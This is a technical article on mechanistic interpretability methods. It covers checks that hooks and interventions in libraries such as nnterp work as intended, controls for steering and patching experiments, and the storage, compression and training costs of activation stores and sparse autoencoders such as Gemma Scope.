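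A 2026 replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 checked its implementation in two ways. The lens, introduced by Anthropic researchers, reads likely tokens from a middle layer. It multiplies the layer's activation by a matrix of derivatives of the last layer's activation with respect to that layer's, then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding. With the identity as the matrix, the result should equal that of the logit lens, an older method that applies only the last two steps. The replication found a difference of exactly zero. It also compared the derivatives with finite-difference estimates in fp64 and found a largest relative error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. This second check had been unreliable in fp32 because the residual stream in GPT-2's late layers is so large that small changes are lost in rounding.

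The Jacobian lens then predicted the model's next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. The checks make a faulty gradient an unlikely explanation, but they can't show whether the matrix was fitted on suitable data. Leaving out the first tokens of each text when fitting the matrix improved the correct token's median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still much worse than the logit lens.

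## How nnterp checks that an intervention does what its code intends

When Llama and Qwen layers began to return a tensor instead of a tuple, in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, some steering code stopped reaching most of the batch. This hook runs without error on both older and newer versions:

```python
def hook(module, inputs, output):
    output[0][:] += v
```

Take a batch of eight prompts with 14 tokens each and Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096:

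| | Layer returns a tuple | Layer returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output` | tuple, first item (8, 14, 4096) | (8, 14, 4096) |
| `output[0]` | (8, 14, 4096) | (14, 4096) |
| Prompts steered | all eight | the first |

If the vector raises the logit difference by 2.0 in every prompt it reaches, the bug lowers the average over the batch to 0.25. The vector then looks weak, and nothing in the result suggests an error in the code. A trial run on one prompt wouldn't reveal the bug, because the vector does reach the first prompt.

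Other ways of writing the hook fail visibly. On the new versions, `output[0][:, -1, :]` raises an error because `output[0]` has only two axes. The opposite mismatch, where a layer returns a tuple but the library expects a tensor, also fails visibly. sbhavani (2026), in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, repaired an example in an NVIDIA repository that had stopped working because its custom Llama layer still returned a tuple. That fix dates the change to version 4.57, so testing the installed version is safer than relying on a version number.

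Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* lists six breaking changes but omits the change to the layers' return type, so reading the release notes would not have been enough to catch it. The notes do describe a refactoring that moved the handling of optional outputs, such as attention weights, out of each model's forward pass. This refactoring probably removed the tuple.

### What nnterp tests when it loads a model

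Dumas reports that nnterp's automatic tests caught the change on the first day. A shape test is enough to detect it, since `output[0]` has two axes instead of three. nnterp now checks whether a model's layers return tuples, so `model.layers_output[5]` gives the residual stream in both cases.

Dumas lists four things that the tests verify when a model loads:

- The modules' outputs have the expected shapes.
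- The attention probabilities sum to 1.
- Interventions affect the model's output.
- Skipping layers, which passes a layer's input straight on as its output, preserves causality.

nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds a test that the library has found each module and given it the right standard name. The tests of attention probabilities run only if the user has asked for access to them, which also switches the model to eager attention.

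The tests have some gaps. nnterp's *Documentation* shows that the function that checks attention probabilities tests only one layer, the first by default. Users who plan to run the model remotely should set `allow_dispatch=False`, which makes nnterp skip the tests that need the model's weights. It can still check the shape of the attention probabilities, but not whether they sum to 1 or whether changing them alters the logits. A model may also transform the probabilities after the point where nnterp reads them. Calling `model.attention_probabilities.print_source()` shows where that point is in Hugging Face's code.

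nnterp warns the user if its developers have not tested the installed versions of nnsight and transformers. This command then runs the tests on small models with the same architecture:

```
python -m nnterp run_tests --class-names "LlamaForCausalLM"
```

Dumas calls the tests sanity checks, not a guarantee of correctness. They cover the library's access to the model, so they can't detect a mistake in the experiment itself, such as using the wrong layer or token position. The experimenter has to write checks for those mistakes.

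### Seven checks for an intervention

The function below edits the residual stream after the sixth layer of GPT-2 small. It records the stream just before the edit, and a separate hook records what the next layer receives.

```python
model.eval()
layer, next_layer = model.transformer.h[5], model.transformer.h[6]

def run(ids, edit=lambda x: x):
    before, after = [], []
    def write(module, inputs, output):
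        x = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        before.append(x.clone())
        y = edit(x)
        return (y, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else y
    def read(module, inputs):
        after.append(inputs[0].clone())
    handles = [layer.register_forward_hook(write),
               next_layer.register_forward_pre_hook(read)]
    try:
        with torch.no_grad():
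            logits = model(ids).logits
    finally:
        for handle in handles:
            handle.remove()
    return logits, before, after
```

In the checks, `source` and `dest` are batches of three different prompts, each with 14 tokens and no padding.

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    base = model(dest, output_hidden_states=True)

# 1. The hook runs once and receives the intended layer's output
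same, before, _ = run(dest)
assert len(before) == 1
assert torch.equal(before[0], base.hidden_states[6])

# 2. Replacing the activation with itself changes nothing
assert torch.equal(same, base.logits)

# 3. Patching the whole residual stream reproduces the source run
source_logits, source_acts, _ = run(source)
patched, _, _ = run(dest, lambda x: source_acts[0])
assert torch.equal(patched, source_logits)

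# 4. Steering position 9 leaves positions 0 to 8 unchanged
v = 10 * torch.randn(768, device=model.device)
def steer(x):
    x = x.clone()
    x[:, 9] += v
    return x
steered, before, after = run(dest, steer)
changed = (steered != base.logits).any(-1)
assert changed[:, 9].all() and not changed[:, :9].any()

# 5. The next layer receives the value that the hook wrote
expected = before[0].clone()
expected[:, 9] += v
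assert torch.equal(after[0], expected)

# 6. A very large vector changes every prompt's prediction
big, _, _ = run(dest, lambda x: x + 100 * v)
assert ((big - base.logits)[:, -1].abs().amax(-1) > 1).all()

# 7. The model is back to normal afterwards
with torch.no_grad():
    assert torch.equal(model(dest).logits, base.logits)
```

Each check has blind spots, and some of the others cover them:

| Check | Bugs it catches | Bugs it misses |
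|---|---|---|
| 1. Hook runs | Hook on the wrong layer, or one that never runs or runs twice | Edits that the model discards |
| 2. No-op | Wrong return type, lost outputs, harmful conversion to another number format | Hook that never runs; wrong layer or position |
| 3. Whole-stream patch | Recording at one layer and writing at another; patching only some prompts or tokens | Wrong layer, if the code both records and writes there; wrong position in a later, narrower patch |
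| 4. One position | Position off by one; confusion of the batch and token axes | Extra edits at later positions |
| 5. Reading back | Extra edits, edits to an unused copy, a second hook that overwrites the first | Wrong vector or wrong sign |
| 6. Large vector | Hook that the model bypasses, or that reaches only some prompts | Wrong layer, position or strength |
| 7. Removal | Forgotten hooks, accidental changes to the weights | Forgotten hooks that act only on other inputs |

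The hook from the start of this section passes the no-op check with `v` set to zero. It fails checks 4 and 6, but only because the code tests each prompt in the batch separately. If the code checked only whether any logit in the batch had changed, the change on the first prompt would be enough for the hook to pass.

The expected number of runs in the first check depends on the experiment. For example, generating 20 tokens with the cache takes 20 forward passes, one for the prompt and 19 for single tokens. TransformerLens's `verify_models` tool has a similar step. It first compares a model's output with Hugging Face's, then tests whether the hooks run and gradients flow. If the second test fails, either the code never registered the hook or an in-place operation replaced the tensor the hook received.

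A hook that does nothing passes the no-op check, so the check is informative only when paired with another that requires the hook to change something. For an SAE, the no-op replaces $x$ with $\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})$, the reconstruction plus its own error. The result can differ from $x$ in the last bit, so the check needs a small tolerance here. A large difference means the code computed the error from a different activation, such as one it had already normalised.

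The third check works because later layers get information about the prompt only through the residual stream. Replacing the whole stream at any layer therefore has a normalised effect of exactly 1. The two batches need the same lengths, padding and position ids. The check doesn't apply to architectures in which later layers also read the token embeddings directly, since the destination's tokens would still influence the output.

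The fourth check relies on the causal mask, which stops a token from affecting earlier ones, so steering position 9 should leave positions 0 to 8 unchanged. The check also requires position 9 itself to change, because otherwise code that steered position 10 by mistake would pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, an edit can send a token to a different expert and so change how many tokens each expert processes. This can alter the rounding at earlier positions even if the code is correct.

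A different hook should read back the edited activation. If the editing hook changes a copy of the activation and doesn't return it, printing that copy shows the steered values even though the model never used them.

The large vector should be random. Adding 1,000 to every coordinate has almost no effect in GPT-2 because layer normalisation removes the shift, so correct code would fail the check.

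The `finally` block removes the hooks even if the run stops with an error. Without it, interrupting a notebook cell during the run leaves the hooks attached.

nnterp offers an easy way to test whether prompts in a batch affect each other. Its `steer` function accepts `batch_index=0`, as Dumas shows on the package's page, and then steers only the first prompt. The faulty hook did this by accident, but here it is useful, because the other prompts' logits should stay the same.

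Exact equality is reasonable here because both runs have the same shapes. On a GPU whose kernels vary between runs, the comparison needs a tolerance based on the measured noise floor, and an fp64 run can settle doubtful cases. Interventions that use gradients also need the finite-difference check.

### Random vectors and unrelated prompts

Even a correctly placed intervention can have an effect for an uninteresting reason. A large steering vector shrinks everything else in the normalised copy of the stream, so part of its effect may come from its length alone. The usual control is a random vector of the same length:

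$$r = \lVert \alpha v \rVert \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

One random vector isn't enough, because its effect may be unusually large or small. If the experimenter draws 99 random vectors and the steering vector has a larger effect than all of them, the chance of that result would have been 1 in 100 for a vector with no special direction.

This control is fairly easy to beat because a random vector barely overlaps with the directions that the model uses most. In 768 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.04. A harder control computes the steering vector from shuffled labels. The experimenter randomly reassigns the texts to sets A and B, subtracts the means as before and rescales the result to the original vector's length. The new vector lies among the directions in which real activations vary, but it has no systematic connection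 with the behaviour.

Activation patching needs a different control because it both removes information and adds some. In the invented example from the first section, patching the stream at the changed name moved the logit difference from −2.5 to 2.0, a normalised effect of 0.75. Now suppose the experimenter takes the activation from an unrelated 14-token sentence about a museum, and the logit difference becomes −0.1:

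$$\frac{-0.1 - (-2.5)}{3.5 - (-2.5)} = \frac{2.4}{6.0} = 0.40$$

The museum sentence contains no information about Mary or John, so more than half of the original effect may come from removing the misleading name, and the rest from the information in the clean prompt. Several unrelated sentences are better than one, since a single sentence might happen to favour one of the names.

### Shifting and shuffling the data

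An analysis of stored activations can also contain errors that no check on the hook would reveal. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) studied how compressing stored activations affects the SAEs trained on them. The main measure compares two SAEs. For each latent in the first, the code finds the latent in the second whose activations correlate most strongly with it over the same tokens. It counts a match if the correlation is above 0.9.

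After every change to the code, Yeung reran two controls, one of which compares a set of stored activations with itself and must give a correlation of exactly 1. This detects any step that gives different results when repeated. It can't detect a fault that affects both sides equally, and code that compared an array with itself by mistake would also pass.

The other control shifts one side of the comparison by a single token. This lowered the correlation to between 0.15 and 0.38, depending on the model, layer and storage format. If the correlation had stayed high, either the measure couldn't detect misaligned data or the code was reporting agreement whatever its input. The correlation probably stays above zero because neighbouring tokens share much of their context and some latents stay active over several tokens in a row. So when two datasets that should match have a correlation of about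 0.3, a one-token alignment error is a likely cause.

A third control measured how many matches were due to chance, because each latent had 12,288 candidate matches. When Yeung shuffled the candidates' activations, no correlation came near 0.9. A stricter shuffle, which preserved which latents are active together, showed that chance added at most 0.06 percentage points to the share of matched latents.

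Yeung also tested steering vectors, using the data itself to judge how much variation is normal. The test computes one vector from each half of the texts and measures how differently the two steer the model. A change to the method fails only if its effect is larger than that difference. The difference is about twice the normal variation for vectors computed from the full data, so the test can miss some damage, but a failure is a clear sign that the method has gone wrong.

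### Comparing several engines

All these checks run inside one library, so they can miss errors in how that library implements the model. Comparing engines can expose such errors. According to Lin, Neuronpedia compared interp-engine with other engines and Hugging Face's transformers on more than 50 models. The team found multiple incorrect outputs in other engines and helped to fix them. The announcement doesn't name the engines or describe the errors, so readers can't tell from it which published results they might have affected.

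The team has published the scripts and plans to repeat the comparison periodically. Repetition makes sense because, as with the tuple, a change in a library can break an engine that was correct last month.

Agreement between two engines is weaker evidence if they share code. nnsight and the new TransformerLens loader both run Hugging Face's implementation of the model, so a bug in it would appear in both. interp-engine runs vLLM's implementation by default, so its agreement with Hugging Face is more informative. For a single experiment, repeating one intervention with a plain PyTorch hook and comparing the logits with the library's is often enough, though this tests only the library's interface and not the underlying model implementation.

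### When the code is right and the interpretation is disputed

An intervention can pass every check and still support a wrong conclusion. A well-known dispute concerns subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. For a unit vector $u$, a destination activation $x$ and a source activation $x'$, the patched activation is

$$x + \big(u \cdot (x' - x)\big)\, u$$

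*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) argued that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. In a simplified example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but later layers would add three times its value to the logit difference.

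Take $x = (-1, 0)$, $x' = (1, 0)$ and the direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching along $u$ gives $(0, 1)$, which raises the logit difference by 3. Copying the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$ and has no effect, so the rise doesn't show that the experimenter has found where the model stores the name. The direction combines the first coordinate, which carries the information but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which can affect the output but is normally inactive. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect may well find such a combination.

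Wu and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showing that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides disagree about what can be inferred about the unpatched model from a successful patch, and neither side's case rests on a bug in the patching code. Patching the whole activation as well at least shows whether the question arises.

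## Storing and streaming activations for Gemma Scope

Most of the experiments described so far use activations as soon as the model has computed them. Training an SAE takes millions or billions of activations, and researchers often train many SAEs on the same activations, so they save them to disk in an activation store. Google DeepMind built a very large store for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The paper *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team stored the activations and delivered them to the training jobs.

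### Disk space and read speed

Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, so one activation takes up 14,336 bytes in fp32. The number that identifies the token takes up only 4. For 8 billion tokens at one location in the model, such as the residual stream after one layer, the store needs

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ TiB}$$

A tebibyte (TiB) is $2^{40}$ bytes, about 10% more than a terabyte. The text itself would fit in 32 GB.

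Lieberum and colleagues recorded the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream in every layer. These three locations give 126 datasets for the 42 layers of the 9B model and 78 smaller ones for the 2B model, about 17 PiB in total (1 PiB is 1,024 TiB). The widest SAEs needed 16 billion tokens, and the team also recorded a few layers of the 27B model and kept some spare tokens. The full store came to about 20 PiB, which Google DeepMind (2024) compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

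Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, needed nearly five times as much storage as the first release. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the developers' figure of about 110 petabytes. The first release covered only three layers of its 27B model, while the second covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, including a 27B model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, also trained sparse models that take input from several layers at once, so each batch grows in proportion to the number of layers.

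An SAE is a small network with short training steps, so it needs its data quickly. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with about 131,000 latents. With activations from the 9B model, this requires a read speed of

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 14{,}336 \text{ bytes}}{0.045 \text{ s}} = \frac{56 \text{ MiB}}{0.045 \text{ s}} \approx 1.2 \text{ GiB per second}$$

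At this speed, one pass through 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours. A single hard disk reads perhaps 0.2 GiB per second, which would leave the processors idle more than 80% of the time.

### Preparing the data

Lieberum and colleagues left out the activations at beginning-of-sequence (BOS), end-of-sequence and padding tokens. The model still processes the BOS token, so the activations at ordinary tokens don't change. Leaving out the BOS activations matters because SAE training minimises squared error. If a coordinate is 3,000 at BOS, as in the earlier example, a reconstruction that misses it by 1% adds 900 to the error, and some of the SAE's latents would be used to reconstruct that one position.

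Gemma Scope stored the activations as raw bytes in files (shards) of 10 to 20 GiB and shuffled them in buckets of about a million. A bucket for the 9B model is 13.4 GiB, so it fits in a server's memory.

Shuffling is necessary because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. Suppose every text has 1,000 tokens. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 tokens comes from about four texts. If one is a recipe and another is Python code, the SAE gets a large update for cooking and programming and learns nothing about other subjects until later batches. A rough formula for the number of independent tokens that would give an equally reliable average is

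$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + m\rho}$$

where $n$ is the batch size, $m$ is the average number of other tokens in the batch from the same text, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two tokens of the same text. With an assumed correlation of 0.1:

| Order of the tokens | Texts in a batch | Other tokens from the same text | Equivalent independent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | about 4 | 999 | 41 |
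| Shuffled in buckets of a million | about 980 | 4 | 2,900 |
| Shuffled perfectly | about 4,095 | almost 0 | 4,096 |

Bucket shuffling provides most of the benefit in this example. Lieberum and colleagues likewise suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not test this. McDougall and colleagues kept the same method. With bucket shuffling, about 244 consecutive batches still come from the same thousand texts, which a perfect shuffle would avoid.

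Another way to mix the data is to keep only some tokens from each text. For their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million texts and shuffled them together. This takes more computation per stored activation, but the same disk space holds activations from more texts.

After shuffling, an activation's place in the file no longer shows which token it came from, so it makes sense to save the text number and position as well:

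```python
order = rng.permutation(len(acts))
np.save("acts_0001.npy", acts[order])
np.save("keys_0001.npy", np.stack([text_id, position], axis=1)[order])
```

These keys add less than 0.1% to the size of the store. Both arrays must use the same `order`, as must the MLP inputs and outputs used to train a transcoder. If the code shuffles the inputs and outputs separately, every shape is still correct, but the transcoder learns to predict one token's output from another token's input. To test the store, an experimenter can rerun a few of the saved texts and check that the new activations match the saved ones to within the noise floor.

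### Feeding several training jobs

Researchers usually train several SAEs on the same activations, for example with different penalties on the number of active latents. Gemma Scope includes more than 2,000 SAEs for roughly 200 locations, or about ten per location. If five jobs each read their own data at 1.2 GiB per second, the disks have to deliver 6 GiB per second.

Lieberum and colleagues avoided this by putting servers between the disks and the training jobs. Each server reads one contiguous part of the dataset and keeps batches in memory. All jobs for the same location request batches from the same servers, so one disk read can serve five jobs. As the jobs make requests, each server loads new batches and discards the oldest.

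Jobs run at different speeds because wide SAEs take longer per step and some jobs crash or lose their machines to other work. A slow job may therefore request a batch that the server has already discarded. Each job records which batches it has processed, and the servers can go through the dataset again to supply any it missed.

As a result, two SAEs may have trained on different data or on the same data in a different order. Lieberum and colleagues considered this worth the gain in efficiency. But it makes the SAEs less suitable for a controlled comparison, because a difference between their latents could come from the sparsity setting or the data. For such a comparison, a fixed data order that depends only on the seed is better, even if the slowest job then holds up the others.

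### Storing or recomputing

The alternative is to run the language model during SAE training and discard each activation after use. Suppose generating the activations takes time $G$, writing them to disk takes $W$, and reading them back takes $R$. If training uses every activation $n$ times, storing them is faster when

$$G + W + nR < nG, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{G + W}{G - R}$$

If activations take 10 hours to generate, 5 to write and 1 to read, storing them breaks even with regenerating them for each use at 15 / 9, or about 1.7 uses, so storing saves time from the second use. Several SAEs can use the same activations, or one SAE can make several passes over them.

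Draye and colleagues measured this trade-off for CLT-Forge, their library for training cross-layer transcoders. Reading stored activations was faster than computing them, and the number of uses needed to break even depended on how many workers built the store in parallel. In the example above, four workers would cut the initial 15 hours to 3.75, and storing would save time even on the first use. However, this compares elapsed time rather than total computation, and a run that recomputes its activations could also go faster with three more workers.

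Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more. They write that conditions favour recomputing when disk space is short, disks are slow, or the exact set of SAEs to train is known in advance. If the set is known, a single run of the language model can feed all the SAEs at once. They did not know which SAEs they would train, and they wanted to be able to retrain SAEs at any time.

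The Gemma Scope team expects storing activations to be cheaper than regenerating them in general, which seems too broad. According to *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, Amazon charged about $1.71 per terabyte per day for snapshot storage. At that price, storing the 115 terabytes for one location for ten days costs nearly $2,000. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ in total. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in bf16 needs about 100 hours, which costs $300 at an assumed $3 an hour. The same run also produces the activations for every other location. In full fp32, the run would take more than ten times as long, so storing one location's activations would be cheaper for ten days but not for a hundred. A company with its own disks pays much less for storage, so anyone renting hardware would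 need to redo the calculation with current prices.

Faster inference also strengthens the case for recomputing activations instead of storing them. Goodfire modified an inference engine to collect 3 billion activations from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking in one night.

### Reusing a smaller store

An SAE can also train repeatedly on a small set of stored activations. Bricken and colleagues (2023) advised against this because they had found that avoiding repeated data was important for the best results. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested how much repetition is harmful in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They fixed the total number of activations an SAE processed in training and varied how many were distinct, from all of them down to 1 in 128.

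Most of their runs used the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B after a middle layer. They measured the explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Very small stores clearly reduced it. With 128 million training activations and 16,000 latents, it was 0.58 with 1 million different activations and 0.64 when all of them were different. But the benefit of more data soon levelled off. The table shows the smallest store that came within 0.005 of the best result when training used 1.28 billion activations:

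| Latents | Different activations | Passes through the store | Disk space in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB. The pattern also appeared in other layers, three Qwen3 models, and other types of SAE, and with mathematical text and Python code. Each result comes from a single training run. The required store size depends on the tolerance. In the runs with 640 million activations, halving the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 doubled the required size for three of the four widths.

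Explained variance is also a poor guide for rare features. If a feature occurs with probability $p$ on each token, the chance that it never appears among $U$ independent activations is

$$(1 - p)^U$$

A store of 20 million activations has about a 14% chance of containing no example of a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens. With 160 million activations, the chance is negligible. Both chances are higher in practice because real tokens come in texts about one subject, so a feature's occurrences cluster. The SAE can't learn a missing feature by reusing the store, and the feature's absence barely affects the explained variance. Anyone looking for rare features should therefore store more activations than the table suggests.

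Reuse also saves computation because the language model runs on fewer tokens. If $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of generating one activation and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ is the cost of training on it, the saving compared with generating all $N$ activations is

$$\frac{N(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

If generating activations takes four times as much computation as training the SAE on them, and the SAE makes 16 passes over the data, then regenerating the activations on every pass takes 5 / 1.25 = 4 times as much total computation as generating them once and reusing them. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure the running time.

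For all four widths, the required store is about 1,200 activations per latent. If this held for Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 131,000 latents would need about 2 TiB instead of 104 TiB. That estimate is probably too low, since Gemma Scope's SAEs of this width were trained on six times as many activations as the longest runs in the study. For the widest SAEs, the required store doubled between runs of 640 million and 1.28 billion activations, so it may keep growing with longer training.

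### Two tests of compression

Compression shrinks a store of activations without removing any of them. Yeung compressed 20 million residual stream activations from GPT-2 small in different formats and tested how each format affected SAEs with 12,288 latents.

In the frozen test, Yeung takes an SAE trained on the fp32 activations and compares each latent's activations on the fp32 and compressed versions. In the retraining test, Yeung trains a new SAE on the compressed activations, with the same starting weights and data order. This test measures the share of the original SAE's latents that have a match in the new one, using the correlation threshold of 0.9 described in the previous section. Only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens count.

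| Activations | Bytes per token | Mean correlation, frozen test | Latents matched, retraining test |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32, same seed | 3,072 | 1 | 100% |
| fp16 | 1,536 | 0.99997 | 60.6% |
| 8-bit, one scale per token | 772 | 0.996 | 46.6% |
| 4-bit, standardised | 388 | 0.985 | 38.0% |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 388 | 0.840 | 15.6% |
| fp32, different seed | 3,072 | – | 23.0% |

The first row gives the upper bound. Identical data and an identical seed reproduced the SAE exactly, so any loss of latents in the other rows with the same seed comes from the compression. The last row gives a lower bound by showing how many latents reappear when only the seed changes, which affects the starting weights and the order of the data.

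Switching to fp16 hardly affects the frozen SAE, but retraining loses 39.4% of the latents. When Yeung changed one in a million of the stored fp32 numbers by the smallest possible step, retraining still lost 29.5%. SAE training amplifies tiny differences, so most of the apparent damage from fp16 occurs with almost any change to the data.

Noise of one part in 10 million in the first batch alone reduced the share of matched latents to 64.7%, about the same as the 66.0% with this noise in every batch. The same noise halfway through training left 99.9% of the latents matched. This comes from one seed, but it suggests that the early steps of training determine which latents an SAE will have.

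The retraining percentages are therefore useful only when compared with the floor. The frozen test is the right one for running an existing SAE on stored activations, and fp16 is safe for that use.

### SAEs trained on the same data disagree

The 23.0% floor matters beyond compression because it means that two SAEs with the same data and settings shared fewer than a quarter of their latents under this definition. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap was 15.7% at one layer and 18.4% at another. Changing only the starting weights and keeping the data order gave 23.3% on GPT-2, so a fixed data order doesn't solve the problem. Yeung credits Paulo and Belrose with establishing this instability earlier.

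Many of the unmatched latents have changed instead of disappearing. With a correlation threshold of 0.7, the share matched across seeds rises to 59.4%. Yeung also tried to rebuild each lost latent from the four most similar latents in the other SAE and succeeded for only about 14%, so most of them are not simply combinations of new ones.

Reconstruction error doesn't reveal any of this. SAEs trained on fp32, fp16 and standardised 4-bit activations all left about 13.6% of the variance unexplained, even though many of their latents differed.

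About 16% of the latents in the original SAE had a match under both of the other seeds. These were mostly latents with strong activations, and compression affected them much less. Retraining on fp16 preserved 95.7% of them. It is therefore worth checking whether an SAE with another seed has a similar latent before making a claim about a particular one. This is possible for some layers in Gemma Scope 2, where McDougall and colleagues released extra seeds for one combination of width and sparsity.

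Longer training makes SAEs with different seeds agree more. In GPT-2, training for ten times as many steps raised the match between seeds from 23.0% to 42.3%. At three times the original length, the match was nearly the same with new text (33.4%) as with repeated text (33.3%), so the increase did not come from reusing the same 20 million activations.

### Why simple 4-bit storage fails

A 4-bit format with one scale per token scales each activation vector so that its largest absolute value is 7, then rounds each coordinate to an integer from −7 to 7. If one coordinate is 70 and the others are between −3 and 3, the gap between levels is 70 / 7 = 10, so the others all round to 0. The residual stream often has a few coordinates that are much larger than the rest, as the section on token alignment described.

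Standardising fixes this by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation before rounding. If the large coordinate has a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 2, then 70 becomes 1. If the largest standardised value is now 3, the gap between levels is 3 / 7, or about 0.43, and the other coordinates are no longer lost in rounding. The file stays almost the same size, because the means and standard deviations are stored only once for the whole dataset.

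On GPT-2, standardising raised the share of matched latents from 15.6%, well below the floor, to 38.0%, well above it. Simple 4-bit storage did even worse on Pythia, with 2.8% and 0.8% at the two layers. It also failed tests with probes and steering vectors. Using principal component analysis to keep only the 256 main directions of variation gave 7.8% on GPT-2, so reducing the number of coordinates is not a good alternative.

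The practical benefit of standardised 4-bit storage is less clear. It fits almost four times as many activations as fp16 in the same disk space. But when Yeung trained SAEs on either 79 million 4-bit activations or 20 million fp16 activations, which take up the same space, both sets of SAEs agreed equally well with SAEs trained on new fp32 data. This is consistent with the finding that a small store is often enough. The 4-bit format sped up training by at most 9% on an A100 GPU, and only when the code decompressed the data on the GPU.

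Yeung's longest runs processed 328 million activations, while Gemma Scope's SAEs each processed 4 to 16 billion. This matters because the gap between formats changes with the length of training. On GPT-2, fp16 fell from 2.63 times the floor to 1.20 times with ten times as much training. The main results also apply only to SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, whereas Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. In the JumpReLU tests, fp16 and the better 8-bit and 4-bit formats all came within about three percentage points of the floor, too close to rank them.

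For a new project, 16-bit storage is a reasonable default. If the model runs in bf16, storing its activations in bf16 loses nothing. Using 4 bits makes sense when disk space is very short, provided the activations are standardised first and the effect of 4-bit storage on that model is compared with the effect of changing the seed. This comparison takes four extra training runs.

### Compression in CLT-Forge

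A cross-layer transcoder needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP, so compression matters more than for a single SAE. CLT-Forge rounds activations to 8 bits with one scale per layer, then applies a lossless method such as zstd. It compresses each chunk of data separately so that training can read one at a time. Stronger compression slows writing, but this matters less if training reads the data many times.

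Draye and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 12.5% for CLT-Forge's 8-bit format. In Yeung's study, standardised 4-bit storage had a relative error of about 10%. If the two measures are comparable, CLT-Forge's format is slightly less accurate despite using twice as many bits per number, probably because one large coordinate sets the scale for a whole layer. Standardising each coordinate first would be easy to test. CLT-Forge's trained transcoders explain 70% to 80% of the variance, but Yeung found that compression can change the latents even when reconstruction is good.

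The reported savings are also inconsistent. Draye and colleagues state that compression reduces storage by up to 3.6 times and that it shrank the store for a 300-million-token run on Llama-3.2-1B from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. Dividing 20 by 3.6 gives 5.6 TB, and a fall to 4 TB would be a saving of five times. The starting figure is puzzling too. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, so storing all the MLP inputs and outputs in a 16-bit format takes

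$$3 \times 10^8 \times 16 \times 2 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 39 \text{ TB}$$

A size of 20 TB would be consistent with storing each number in one byte, or in two bytes if only the inputs or only the outputs were stored. Anyone planning a similar run should calculate the size from the array shapes and measure the compression on one shard before buying disk space.

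## Training large sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders

Even with the activations already on disk, a wide SAE can be expensive to train. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives the total number of operations as

$$2NT + 6PT$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the language model, $P$ the number in the SAEs and $T$ the number of tokens. The first term is the language model's forward pass, and the second is the SAEs' forward and backward passes. In the paper's example, a model with 7.6 billion parameters and 28 layers processes 380 million tokens, and every layer has its own SAE. With 8,000 latents per layer, the language model accounts for about 60% of the operations. With 32,000, the SAEs account for over 70%.

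In 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than OpenAI's at this size. Much of the later work on large SAEs uses the paper's methods.

### TopK and the cost of each step

Earlier SAEs used a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. This penalty shrinks every activation, including those that should be large, and its strength needs tuning to reach a chosen L0. Gao and colleagues instead keep the $k$ largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero:

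$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The loss is then just the squared reconstruction error, and L0 equals $k$ by construction.

TopK also makes most of the arithmetic unnecessary. For an SAE with $F$ latents on activations of width $D$, a dense training step multiplies by a matrix of size $F \times D$ six times:

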